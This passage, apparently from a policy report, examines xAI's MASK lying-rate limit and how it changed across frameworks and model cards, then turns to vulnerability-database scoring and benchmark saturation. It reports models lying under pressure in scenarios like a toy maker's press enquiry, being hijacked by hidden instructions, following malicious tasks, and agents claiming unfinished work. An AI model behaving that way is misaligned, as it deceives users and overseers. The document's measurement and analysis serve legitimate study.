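Richard Ren, who led *Safetywashing*, published MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) with a different group of researchers in 2025. MASK counts a model as lying, rather than mistaken, if the model contradicts under pressure what it says without pressure.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a safety report on one of the company's models, describes the procedure, which uses 1,000 questions:

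1. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful and records its answer.
2. In a separate conversation, without the pressure, the tester asks what the model believes.
3. The tester checks whether the two answers agree.

Suppose the tester tells a model to handle press enquiries for a toy maker whose best-selling toy has choked several children. A reporter asks whether the toy is safe, and the model says yes. If the model consistently calls the toy dangerous when given the same facts but no employer to protect, its answer to the reporter counts as a lie. "Belief" here means only an answer that the model gives consistently without pressure.

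The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A model without a consistent belief on a question can't lie by this definition, but the question still counts in the total. Suppose model A has consistent beliefs on 900 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts 450 of them, while model B has consistent beliefs on 600 and contradicts 420. Model B has the lower rate, 42% against 45%, even though it contradicted 70% of its consistent beliefs and model A contradicted 50%. The rate also doesn't count evasive answers as lies, and it gives a lie about a dangerous toy the same weight as a trivial one.

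### From placeholder to pass mark

In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework with placeholders for its limits. For the MASK honesty benchmark, the draft gave a lying rate below "X%", with 50% as an example. It also gave example limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, such as 15% on a virology test and 30% on a set of hacking challenges. xAI planned to publish an updated version within three months but took about six.

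The *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025) set two conditions for releasing a model. The model had to lie on fewer than 1 in 2 MASK questions and answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The framework made the 50% limit on lying, previously an example, a requirement, but dropped the six example limits on dangerous knowledge and skills.

Grok 4 exceeded all six draft limits, scoring 60% on the virology test and 43% on the hacking challenges, for example. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because xAI switched off the model's safeguards for these tests and may have meant the limits for models with safeguards on. Limiting harmful answers is also a sensible alternative to limiting knowledge, since most people who ask about viruses have good reasons. Still, xAI kept the one example that its current model clearly met. Grok 4's model card has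 the same date as the framework and gives a dishonesty rate of 43%, so xAI probably knew that result when it settled on 50%.

The model was also already on sale. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) covered its July release. The framework gives no reason for the 50% threshold, just as the card industry gave none for 4.0.

The August framework also allowed for exceptions, since the expected benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. The draft contained a similar passage, along with a firmer statement that safeguards were adequate only if the benchmark results were within the limits. xAI dropped the firmer statement from the final version.

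Compliance with the limit on biology and chemistry questions is harder to track because xAI didn't report an answer rate for them in the first three model cards. The fourth, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), gives results for a filter that blocks such questions before they reach the model. The filter missed 3% of the biology questions and none of the chemistry ones, but these figures rose to 20% and 12% when testers added text designed to get past it. xAI had not specified whether the limit of 1 in 20 applied to such attacks. The model may still refuse a question that gets past the filter, so the true answer rates could be lower than the filter's miss rates.

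### Two releases above the limit

The model cards give these dishonesty rates:

| Date of card | Model | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | Yes |
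| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Yes |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |
| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67%, with corrected grading | No published limit |
| 17 August 2026 (revised) | Grok 4.6 | 1.90%, with corrected grading | No published limit |

The first failure came six days after xAI set the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the coding model had a higher dishonesty rate than Grok 4, but doesn't mention that the rate also exceeded xAI's limit. xAI expected few people to use the model as a general assistant, and concluded that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because the training had taught the model to answer every request that didn't show clear intent to do something xAI prohibited.

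Grok 4 Fast followed in September. It can reason before answering or answer at once, and only the reasoning mode met the limit. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also reports that the dishonesty rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without it, when testers added three sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The sentences told the model to answer truthfully, not to mislead the user, and to mention the truth if asked for incorrect information.

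xAI released the model without those sentences, although elsewhere in the same card it reported that it had adopted this kind of instruction. It recommended that developers who cared about truthfulness add the instruction themselves and leave reasoning on. A short instruction could therefore change the score by 26 points, far more than the gap between most of these models. It also makes Grok 4 Fast hard to compare with Grok 4, which xAI had tested with an instruction to be honest.

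### How close Grok 4.1 came

Grok 4.1 met the limit in both modes, but the reasoning mode passed by only about ten answers. The rule allowed at most 499 lies in 1,000 questions, and the reasoning mode's 49% rate is about 490. If the questions are a random sample of similar questions a tester could have written, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 52%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 49% or less slightly more than a quarter of the time.

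The model met the rule as written, which covered only its MASK score. But this result is weak evidence that the model would lie less than half the time on other questions of this kind.

The rise from Grok 4's 43% to 49% is probably real, since chance would rarely produce a six-point gap between two tests of this size. The rise to 46% in the other mode could be chance. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced Grok 4.1's lying. It was presumably comparing the model with the same model before that training, because the card shows that Grok 4 lied less than Grok 4.1.

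### Measures without a pass mark

xAI also measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistake. In this test, a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, and the tester measures how much the model's accuracy suffers. Other tests measured how often a model carried out malicious tasks with software tools, and how often an attacker could hijack it by hiding instructions in the material it was working on. None of these had a pass mark. The table gives results for the reasoning mode where a model has two:

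| Test | Grok 4 | Grok Code Fast 1 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty (limit 50%) | 43% | 71.9% | 47% | 49% | 27% |
| Sycophancy | 7% | Not tested | 10% | 19% | 4% |
| Malicious tasks carried out | 14% | 17% | 8% | 14% | 30% |
| Successful hijacking | 2% | 26.9% | 0% | 5% | 33% |

Sycophancy rose sharply in Grok 4.1, to 19% with reasoning and 23% without. Dishonesty also got worse, which suggests that xAI had not neglected sycophancy to concentrate on honesty. The more likely cause is that xAI built Grok 4.1 for more natural conversation and trained it partly on human feedback. The company had warned in its own framework that training a model directly on people's preferences might make it more sycophantic.

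Grok 4.20 comes closer to the expected pattern, because its dishonesty score fell while its scores for hijacking and malicious tasks rose. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) tentatively attributes part of the improvement in honesty to better instruction following. It also attributes to this ability the model's greater tendency to cooperate when a system prompt encouraged misuse, which happened in 32% of trials, compared with 16% for Grok 4. One change in training may therefore have improved the score that had a limit and worsened others that had none. However, sycophancy also improved, although it had no limit.

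Political bias is missing from the table because xAI reported it for only some models. xAI tests for it by asking pairs of politically opposed questions and rating the difference in tone from 0 to 1. Grok 4 scored 0.36 and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.79. xAI left this test out of the cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, so a reader can't tell whether it fixed the problem.

### The promise becomes enforceable

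On 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) replaced its framework with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. It kept both limits and stated that the document complied with the new law. It repeated its August statement that it planned to add limits for other benchmarks, but it had added none.

SB 53 penalises developers that break their own frameworks, so the MASK limit was no longer purely voluntary. If xAI had released another model that scored 71.9% on MASK while the December framework was in force, California's attorney general could have argued that the company had violated that framework.

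That case could have failed. xAI's lawyers could have relied on the passage about benefits outweighing a benchmark's risks, which xAI had kept. They might also have argued that a test of lying has little to do with catastrophic risk, the subject of the law. The state could reasonably have pointed out that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, and that xAI had placed the MASK limit in its section on loss of control.

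The two releases above the limit came before the law took effect. Grok 4.20, released under the December framework, scored 27%, well below the limit, but on what xAI calls a "modified version" of MASK. The card doesn't explain the modification or give the number of questions. It lists the result beside Grok 4's 43%, the same figure xAI had published for the original test. Some of the 16-point fall may therefore come from the change in the test.

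Grok 4.20 also has a mode in which several copies of the model work together, but xAI published no MASK result for it. The company explained that the test must replace the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions each copy needs. This is a reasonable technical obstacle, but it left xAI without a published score to show the mode met the limit.

### The number disappears

xAI changed the framework again on 30 June 2026. The new version (xAI, 2026) contains neither limit and doesn't mention MASK. The company still tests models for deception and sycophancy, but it now compares the evidence with risk tiers, adds a safety margin and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The published text doesn't define the tiers, and its description of how the company accepts risks doesn't explain why the two limits were removed.

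The new rule is stricter in one respect. xAI has removed the passage that allowed benefits to outweigh a bad benchmark result, and it commits to releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. But outsiders can't check that overall judgement the way they could have checked a MASK score of 71.9% against a limit of 50%.

Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated six days later, gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67% and describes it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". This supports the obvious reading of the June framework, that MASK is no longer a gate.

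The company may have other limits that it has not published. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's dangerous knowledge is below the safety thresholds in the June framework, but the public version of that framework contains no such thresholds. They could be in a fuller document that only staff or regulators see.

The grading of MASK had also changed. Under what SpaceXAI calls MASK-Rectified, a false statement doesn't count as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and is aware of it. This is a reasonable exception, because an actor's lines aren't sincere claims. But MASK often works by assigning the model a role, and the reporter in the toy example would get the same false answer whether or not it counted as a lie. The score therefore depends heavily on how readily the grader accepts that the model is acting.

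SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.6 card on 12 August and corrected several results, including the MASK result, five days later. The corrected dishonesty rate is 1.90%, nearly three times that of Grok 4.5 but still very low. A 50% limit would be almost meaningless on this version of the test. The company has since released another model with its own card, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*.

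### Critical and innocent readings

A post on the online forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called the 50% limit "comically bad" and objected that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its own framework with Grok Code Fast 1. It also questioned how anyone worried about losing control of AI could treat a coding agent as a minor case. The objection about acknowledgement is hard to answer, because xAI could have invoked the passage about benefits but instead argued that the risk was low and didn't mention the limit.

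xAI had a stronger case that the test didn't suit the model. A programmer who wants a bug fixed is unlikely to put the model in a situation like the one with the toy maker. xAI also found that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4. However, it had run the test because people could use the model for general chat, which weakens its later argument that the result mattered little. For a coding agent that reads files from strangers, the rise in successful hijacking from 2% to 26.9% was arguably more worrying than the MASK score.

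A better honesty test for such a model would check whether it claims to have done work that it hasn't. SpaceXAI now has a test for this, FalseClaimBench, which compares an agent's report with the actual state of the files. Grok 4.5 scored 84% and the best of the three rival models scored 65%, with higher scores meaning fewer invented claims. FalseClaimBench is more relevant to programmers than MASK, but SpaceXAI designed it in-house and has published no pass mark.

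Two of xAI's choices are also evidence against deliberate gaming, because a company that cared only about appearing to meet its limit would have made neither. It released Grok 4 Fast without three sentences that it knew would cut the reasoning mode's score to 21%, and it published the worse figures. It also published the 71.9% figure.

The fall from 43% to under 2% may include a real improvement in honesty. xAI reports that it penalised deception and other harmful tendencies when it trained Grok 4.20. But the test changed as well as the models. If 40 of Grok 4's 43 points came from obvious role-play, it would have scored 3% on the corrected test, leaving little room for improvement. SpaceXAI could separate the two effects by grading Grok 4's old answers under the new rule, or Grok 4.6's answers under the old one. Neither result appears in its cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6.

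The EU's Code of Practice may provide an innocent explanation for the missing limits. The June framework uses the Code's terms and structure, and the Code calls for developers to consider far more than one benchmark, so a single limit on MASK would have been a poor way to meet it. But the Code also calls for measurable tiers, so it doesn't explain why the public version has no numbers at all. SB 53 gave xAI a reason to remove them by making precise promises riskier. The timing fits both explanations, and xAI may have acted for both reasons.

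### The six predictions

This case most clearly supports the prediction that exceptions multiply. Within about a month of setting the limit, xAI had released two models with results above it. The company called neither release an exception and later removed the numerical limit, so a count of formal exceptions would have been zero.

xAI's conduct gives some support to the prediction about lenient testing and narrow scope. xAI ran the tests itself, chose the system prompts, changed the grading and left one mode of Grok 4.20 without a score. It had plausible reasons for much of this, but it did not have to convince an outside tester.

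Errors in a score should also affect any gate that uses it. If the original version of MASK did count acting as lying, that error affected xAI's limit from the start, and Grok Code Fast 1 may have failed partly because of it. xAI's own tests had faults too. In November 2025, it disclosed that its earlier refusal results, presented as covering six languages, came only from English prompts. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 5% with it off. The earlier model cards had reported rates that rounded to zero.

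Little evidence supports the prediction that work shifts towards whatever the pass mark measures. The results for Grok 4.20 suggest that it does, but those for Grok 4.1 suggest the opposite. The dispute did not centre on scores near the pass mark either, since the LessWrong post was about a score nearly 22 points above it. Grok 4.1's 49% looks suspiciously close to the pass mark, but a single result like that could easily be a coincidence.

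The evidence mostly contradicts the prediction that technical detail disappears. The cards kept separate results for different modes and reported tests on which the models did poorly. Detail disappeared from the framework instead, so the public can no longer see what result would stop a release.

This evidence covers one company and a few models, with no similar developer to show what would have happened without a threshold. It also doesn't show that xAI was less careful than developers that never published a threshold, since they had none to miss publicly.

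## When the score's source changes or falls behind

xAI controlled both its rule and its test. The PCI Security Standards Council controls only the rule. It decides that a scan fails at 4.0, but most of the scores come from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US government runs for a much wider public. The council doesn't set the database's budget or choose which flaws its analysts examine, and no law requires the analysts to score every flaw.

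### How the database fell behind

The NVD's troubles began with the contract that supplied its analysts. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), a larger company bought the contractor in January 2021, so the contractor could no longer renew a contract meant for small businesses. Managers at NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, knew this by July 2022 but had no replacement when the contract lapsed in February 2024. Around the same time, the US cybersecurity agency CISA stopped funding the database. It had provided nearly $3.8 million the year before, about half of the database's funding.

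Scoring almost stopped, and in May 2024 NIST signed a new contract and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. That would have meant processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. The inspectors thought one weekday was a reasonable time to analyse a flaw that attackers were already using, and found that NIST took longer for 34% of these flaws.

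In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every reported flaw (NIST, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists the three groups it now prioritises: flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws affecting US federal systems, and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical. Other flaws still get an entry, but NIST schedules them for analysis only if someone asks by email and it has time. It also no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that submitted a flaw has supplied one.

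NIST's decision is a sensible way to use a small staff, and it puts known attacks ahead of severity, as many critics of CVSS recommend. But it also changed how a card-security scan works. A flaw in a small shop's booking plugin may not belong to any of the three groups until attackers start using it.

More changes may follow. In August 2026, NIST asked the public 30 questions about modernising the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), with comments closing on 13 October. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reports NIST's view that methods based on "periodic scanning, static prioritization, and manual remediation" are becoming inadequate. A quarterly scan with a fixed pass mark fits that description. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), one question is whether current severity scoring systems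 are sufficient, so the kind of score that the card industry uses is under review. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* adds that the agency is building V-etalon, an AI tool to help analyse flaws.

### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

NIST is trying to catch up while the number of flaws grows faster than anyone expected. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) show how steep the rise has been:

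| Month | CVEs published | Scored 4.0 or above | No CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3,009 | 2,823 | 60 |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 3,962 | 167 |
| May 2026 | 6,824 | 5,853 | 681 |
| August 2026 | 12,252 | 11,155 | 691 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 14,944 | 1,493 |

NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, more than in any earlier year. The same effort would cover less than 40% of the flaws published so far in 2026.

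Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-driven searching accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing". His claim is hard to confirm because few records credit AI. By July, VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited 442 to Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos Preview model did much to start the alarm.

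An earlier forecast gives a rough check on Bressers's "majority". Computer Weekly reported that in February FIRST, which owns CVSS, expected about 60,000 CVEs in 2026 and put the chance of more than 118,000 at 10%. If December matches November, the total will be about 123,000, roughly double the forecast. AI probably explains much of the excess, but APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also cites organisations clearing their own backlogs, more security advisories on GitHub, and closer scrutiny of neglected open-source projects. Bressers's claim is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured it.

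VulnCheck found that published flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while flaws known to be exploited rose by only 10%. About 1.4% of all new flaws are exploited, and the rate for those credited to AI was almost the same. Both rates may rise as more evidence of attacks surfaces. The median time from publication to exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

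About 95% of scored flaws in November 2026 reached 4.0, the score at which a scan fails. The share was about the same a year earlier, but the number of flaws that would fail a scan rose more than fivefold. A merchant only has to deal with flaws in software it runs, so its own list may have grown far less. But needless repairs take up technicians' time and may also do damage. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes outages that November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking things.

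### When the tester supplies the number

If the NVD has no score for a flaw, the ASV calculates one. This used to fill occasional gaps. Now that NIST leaves many flaws unanalysed on purpose, the ASV, which the merchant pays, will more often supply the score that determines whether the merchant passes.

Someone else has usually published a score. The inspector general found that nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVEs included a score in August 2025, and CISA adds scores for many of the rest. A careful ASV would look at these, but Praetorian's order of sources doesn't include them. For the 1,493 flaws in November that had no score in Epoch AI's data, there may be no other score to compare with the ASV's.

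Suppose a shop's booking plugin leaks a little customer data and NIST hasn't scored the flaw. An ASV that thinks the attack is easy would score it 5.3 and fail the shop, while one that thinks it needs some preparation would score it 3.7 and pass it. Both could be scoring honestly, and fewer of these disagreements can now be settled by a score from the shared database.

To test how well scorers agree, three of the inspectors' own cybersecurity specialists divided up 72 randomly chosen flaws so that two people would score each one. They completed 69, and the two vectors matched for only eight. The inspectors describe this as scores agreeing 12% of the time, which probably understates how often the scores agreed, because different vectors can produce the same score. NIST points out that its analysts have several months of training and that it double-checks their work.

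Inconsistent scoring changes whether a flaw passes only when two scorers land on opposite sides of 4.0. The inspectors don't report how often that happens, but it is probably much less often than the scorers' vectors differ, since so few flaws score near or below 4.0. Inconsistent scoring should therefore cause harm mostly with mild flaws, such as the plugin's leak. An ASV that wanted to please its customers would also find it easiest to be lenient about these, because a low score for a mild flaw is easy to defend.

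A missing product name can do more damage than a missing score, because a scanner that relied on the record wouldn't match the flaw to the shop's software. It would report nothing, and the shop would pass. NVD analysts add machine-readable data on which products and versions each flaw affects. CISA stopped doing this in December 2024, partly because it took so long, so NIST is now the only government source. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, says in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records lack one. ASVs also write their own checks, but they have far more flaws to cover than they did a year ago.

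### One flaw under two versions

A verdict can also change when the database adopts a new version of CVSS. POODLE (CVE-2014-3566), the widespread flaw with a low score, is an example. It affects SSL 3.0, an old way of encrypting web traffic, and lets an attacker who can intercept a connection recover small pieces of the encrypted data, such as the cookie that keeps a customer logged in.

Under CVSS 2.0, the NVD scored POODLE at 4.3. An analyst rated the attack's complexity as medium and the loss of confidentiality as partial:

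- Impact = 10.41 × 0.275 = 2.86
- Exploitability = 20 × 1.0 × 0.61 × 0.704 = 8.59
- Base score = 1.176 × (0.6 × 2.86 + 0.4 × 8.59 − 1.5) = 4.3

CVSS 3.1 has no medium rating for complexity, and the NVD chose high. The newer version also counts the victim's involvement as a separate obstacle. Although the analyst decided that the damage could cross a security boundary, which raises the score, the result was lower:

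- Impact = 7.52 × (0.22 − 0.029) = 1.44, ignoring a negligible last term
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62
- Base score = 1.08 × (1.44 + 1.62) = 3.301, which rounds up to 3.4

A shop with this flaw would fail under the older score and pass under the newer one, although the attack is the same. In this case, the council revised PCI DSS in 2015 to phase out SSL 3.0 regardless of the flaw's CVSS score.

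A move to CVSS 4.0 could instead raise the scores of mild flaws. The invented shop's hard-to-exploit information leak scores 3.7 under version 3.1, but the equivalent answers give 6.3 under version 4.0. If the council adopted the new scores and kept the old pass mark, its scan would become stricter, perhaps unintentionally. For now, the council's order of sources leaves version 4.0 out. The consultancy TrustedSec, in *PCI DSS Vulnerability Management*, likewise advises firms that score their own flaws to stay with version 3.1 until the NVD moves to the new version. When that happens, the council will have to decide what a score of 4.0 should mean on a scale it didn't design.

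### How AI tests go out of date

CVSS versions last for years, while an AI benchmark may be useful for only a few months. Benchmarks usually stop being useful because they saturate, meaning that most models score near the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

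Hacking tests are a good example. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and help from human experts. By the last quarter of 2025, the company considered them "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits if people distrust the public tests, but the testing laboratory Irregular also released a harder test in June 2026.

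The effect of saturation on a gate depends on what a high score means. If it means that a model is safe, every model passes and the gate stops nothing. If it means that a model has a dangerous ability, every model triggers the rule, and the developer can't tell which ones could carry out a real attack. Slater thinks current tests are "very far away" from showing that.

Leaked questions can make a test look saturated before it is. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming tasks that developers widely used to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on it. Several companies' models could reproduce parts of the original solutions, a sign that the tasks had entered their training data. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found that the automatic checks for at least 59% of them rejected correct solutions.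 A higher score on such a test may come from better programming or from memorized solutions, and faulty checks cause some of the remaining failures.

When test owners correct faulty questions, the scores change too. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, came out in January 2025 with 3,000 questions, and its organisers had cut it to 2,500 by April. In July, the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Correcting those answers would improve the exam, but it would also lower the score of any model that had learned the wrong ones.

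Changing a test's grader can matter just as much. In 2026, SpaceXAI stopped counting obvious role-play as lying on its honesty test, so its new scores can't be compared with the old 50% limit.

### Right once and right every time

A saturated test can sometimes become useful again if its owner changes the scoring and keeps the questions. In November, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, which they built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Of the 18 models they tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

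At around 97%, a test of 544 questions has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the single-try scores hardly separate the best five models. They also give little idea of how reliable a model is. In a hypothetical exam with five tries per question, a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each try right would get all five right on only 86% of the questions. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, repetition would make no difference. The fall to 86% means many of the models' mistakes are scattered among questions they can usually answer.

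Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its minimum, which is what a gate is usually meant to establish. With a pass mark of 95%, all five models would pass under the single-try rule, but their average under the consistency rule would be nine points too low. The exam isn't a safety test, and the researchers chose questions that are hard for models, so neither figure measures how often models fail in everyday use. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a model used only for text might do considerably better.

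### Who may move the pass mark

Any correction to a test can change which models pass, even if the required score stays the same. Suppose a law requires 90% on a test of 1,000 questions, and a model fails with 880 right. The test's owner then removes 50 faulty questions, 10 of which the model had got right. The model now has 870 out of 950, or 91.6%, and passes. The owner was right to remove the questions, but doing so changed the result without anyone voting to let the model through.

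Lawmakers therefore have to choose between naming a particular edition of a test, which will become outdated, and letting the test's owner revise it, which gives a company, university or consortium the power to make the law stricter or looser. If Armadin is right, a law passed in early 2025 that named a public hacking benchmark would have been useless by the end of the year. Developers would also have had a fixed set of questions to practise on. An owner's revisions are harder for outsiders to notice when the test is secret, and US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models.

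China's standard sets the 90% pass mark in a published document but requires each company to refresh its questions every month. The monthly refresh keeps the test current, but 90% may be easier or harder to reach in December than in June.

Standards bodies have long handled a similar problem by distinguishing between dated references, which point to one edition of another document, and undated references, which point to whatever edition is current. The card industry's scan uses something in between. The council decides which versions of CVSS count, so a new formula can't take effect without its agreement, but the NVD can change the score of any flaw at any time.

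The council is just as careful with its own documents. Its software standard reached version 2.0 in 2026, but assessors in its programme for encrypted payment systems needed the council's permission to use it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *P2PE v3.2 Program Guide Update and New Secure Software v2.0 ROV Template* (2026) announced a one-page appendix that gave them permission, along with a new reporting template. According to the announcement, the template added no security requirements. This procedure leaves a public record of who allowed the change and when.

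New editions also come with transition periods. The council published version 4.0 of PCI DSS in March 2022 and retired version 3.2.1 two years later. It gave firms until 31 March 2025 to meet some of the new requirements. Organisations certified under ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, had three years to move to the 2022 edition. The overlap gives firms time to adapt and assessors time to learn the new rules before anyone can fail under them.

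A two-year overlap would be too long for most AI tests, because both editions might be saturated before it ended. A shorter one could still show whether a revision had made the pass mark easier or harder to reach. The test's owner would run both editions on the same models and publish the scores. If the old pass mark was 90%, and models that scored 90% on the old edition typically scored 82% on the new one, a regulator could set the new mark at 82% to keep the standard about the same, or openly choose another. This works only while the old edition still separates the models. Once they all score 97%, nobody can tell which score on the new edition corresponds to the old pass mark, so the owner has to start on a replacement while the current test still seems to be working.

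## Designing a certification test that keeps the detail

Replacing a test that is no longer useful with a newer edition would still leave approval dependent on one number. Security agencies have spent several years trying other ways to decide what needs fixing, and AI developers and evaluators have begun their own experiments. All of the alternatives have drawbacks, usually that they take more staff time or are harder to check.

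### Adding context to the CVSS score

The smallest change would be to add the optional CVSS metrics that the card industry's scan leaves out, which cover threats and an organisation's own circumstances. The National Vulnerability Database publishes only base scores, so each merchant or its scanning company would have to work out the rest.

The two information leaks on the invented shop's server show what would happen. CVSS 3.1 multiplies the weight for lost confidentiality by 0.5 if secrecy matters little on that machine, and by 1.5 if it matters a great deal:

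| Importance of confidentiality | Easy leak | Hard leak |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Medium (no change) | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| High | 6.1 | 4.4 |

The adjusted scores fit the server better, but a shop that honestly answered "high" would fail because of a leak it can currently ignore. Answering "low" wouldn't prevent a failure on the easy leak. Even if an official patch existed and nobody had shown that an attack worked, the formula would multiply 4.6 by 0.91 and 0.95 to get 3.98, which rounds up to 4.0 and still fails. The scan would improve little, and merchants would have a reason to understate what their systems hold.

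### Starting from known attacks

Another option is to start from CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). A November 2021 directive required federal agencies to fix everything on it. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives the usual deadlines as 14 days for newer flaws and six months for older ones.

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is short and its meaning is clear. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 984 entries in August 2023, about 0.5% of all CVEs. But a flaw appears only after someone has been attacked through it and CISA has learned of the attack. The paper adds that a dangerous flaw can also be left off because it has no patch or because the software maker won't cooperate. Some of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which produces a competing score, but we don't need to rely on their judgment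 to see that a list of past attacks can't cover new ones.

Even a short list can be too long for many organisations. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days.

### A decision tree, worked for one flaw

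*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback et al., 2019) proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to avoid some of the problems with CVSS. In SSVC, an analyst answers a few questions in order, and the answers lead to an action instead of a score. Jonathan Spring and Art Manion, who both worked on the paper, had also worked on the 2018 critique of CVSS's arithmetic.

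CISA (2022) published its own version of the tree with four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner. "Act" means involving senior leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

A flaw in Sitemagic, a program for running websites, makes a good example. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, from the Carnegie Mellon centre that developed SSVC, describes a small business that sells through a Sitemagic site. Anyone with a login can upload a file and run any code on the server. Only the web designer and the IT administrator have logins. The National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw at 7.2. Under CISA's tree, the business would work through these questions:

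1. **Is anyone exploiting it?** The evidence given to CERT/CC's analysts listed exploitation as active, because the database linked to attack code.
2. **Can attackers automate the attack?** Probably not. CISA treats the need to log in as a barrier that usually prevents this.
3. **How much control does an attacker gain?** Total control, since the code runs with system privileges.
4. **How much does the system matter to the organisation and the public?** The business relies heavily on the site, so the answer is "high" if it considers the site essential.

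The result is "Act". If the site only supported the business's main work, the result would be "Attend", and if it did neither, "Track". CISA wrote this last question for governments and critical infrastructure, so a shop has to adapt it.

The first answer is the least certain, because published attack code shows that an attack works but not that anyone has carried one out. CISA's guide has a separate answer for that situation, "public PoC" (proof of concept), which would lower the result from "Act" to "Attend". The tree's main benefit is that people can see which answer changed the outcome and look for better evidence about it.

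Its main cost is inconsistency. In CERT/CC's pilot, six analysts judged nine flaws from identical information. CERT/CC measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for what chance would produce:

| Question or result | Agreement |
|---|---|
| State of exploitation | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 |
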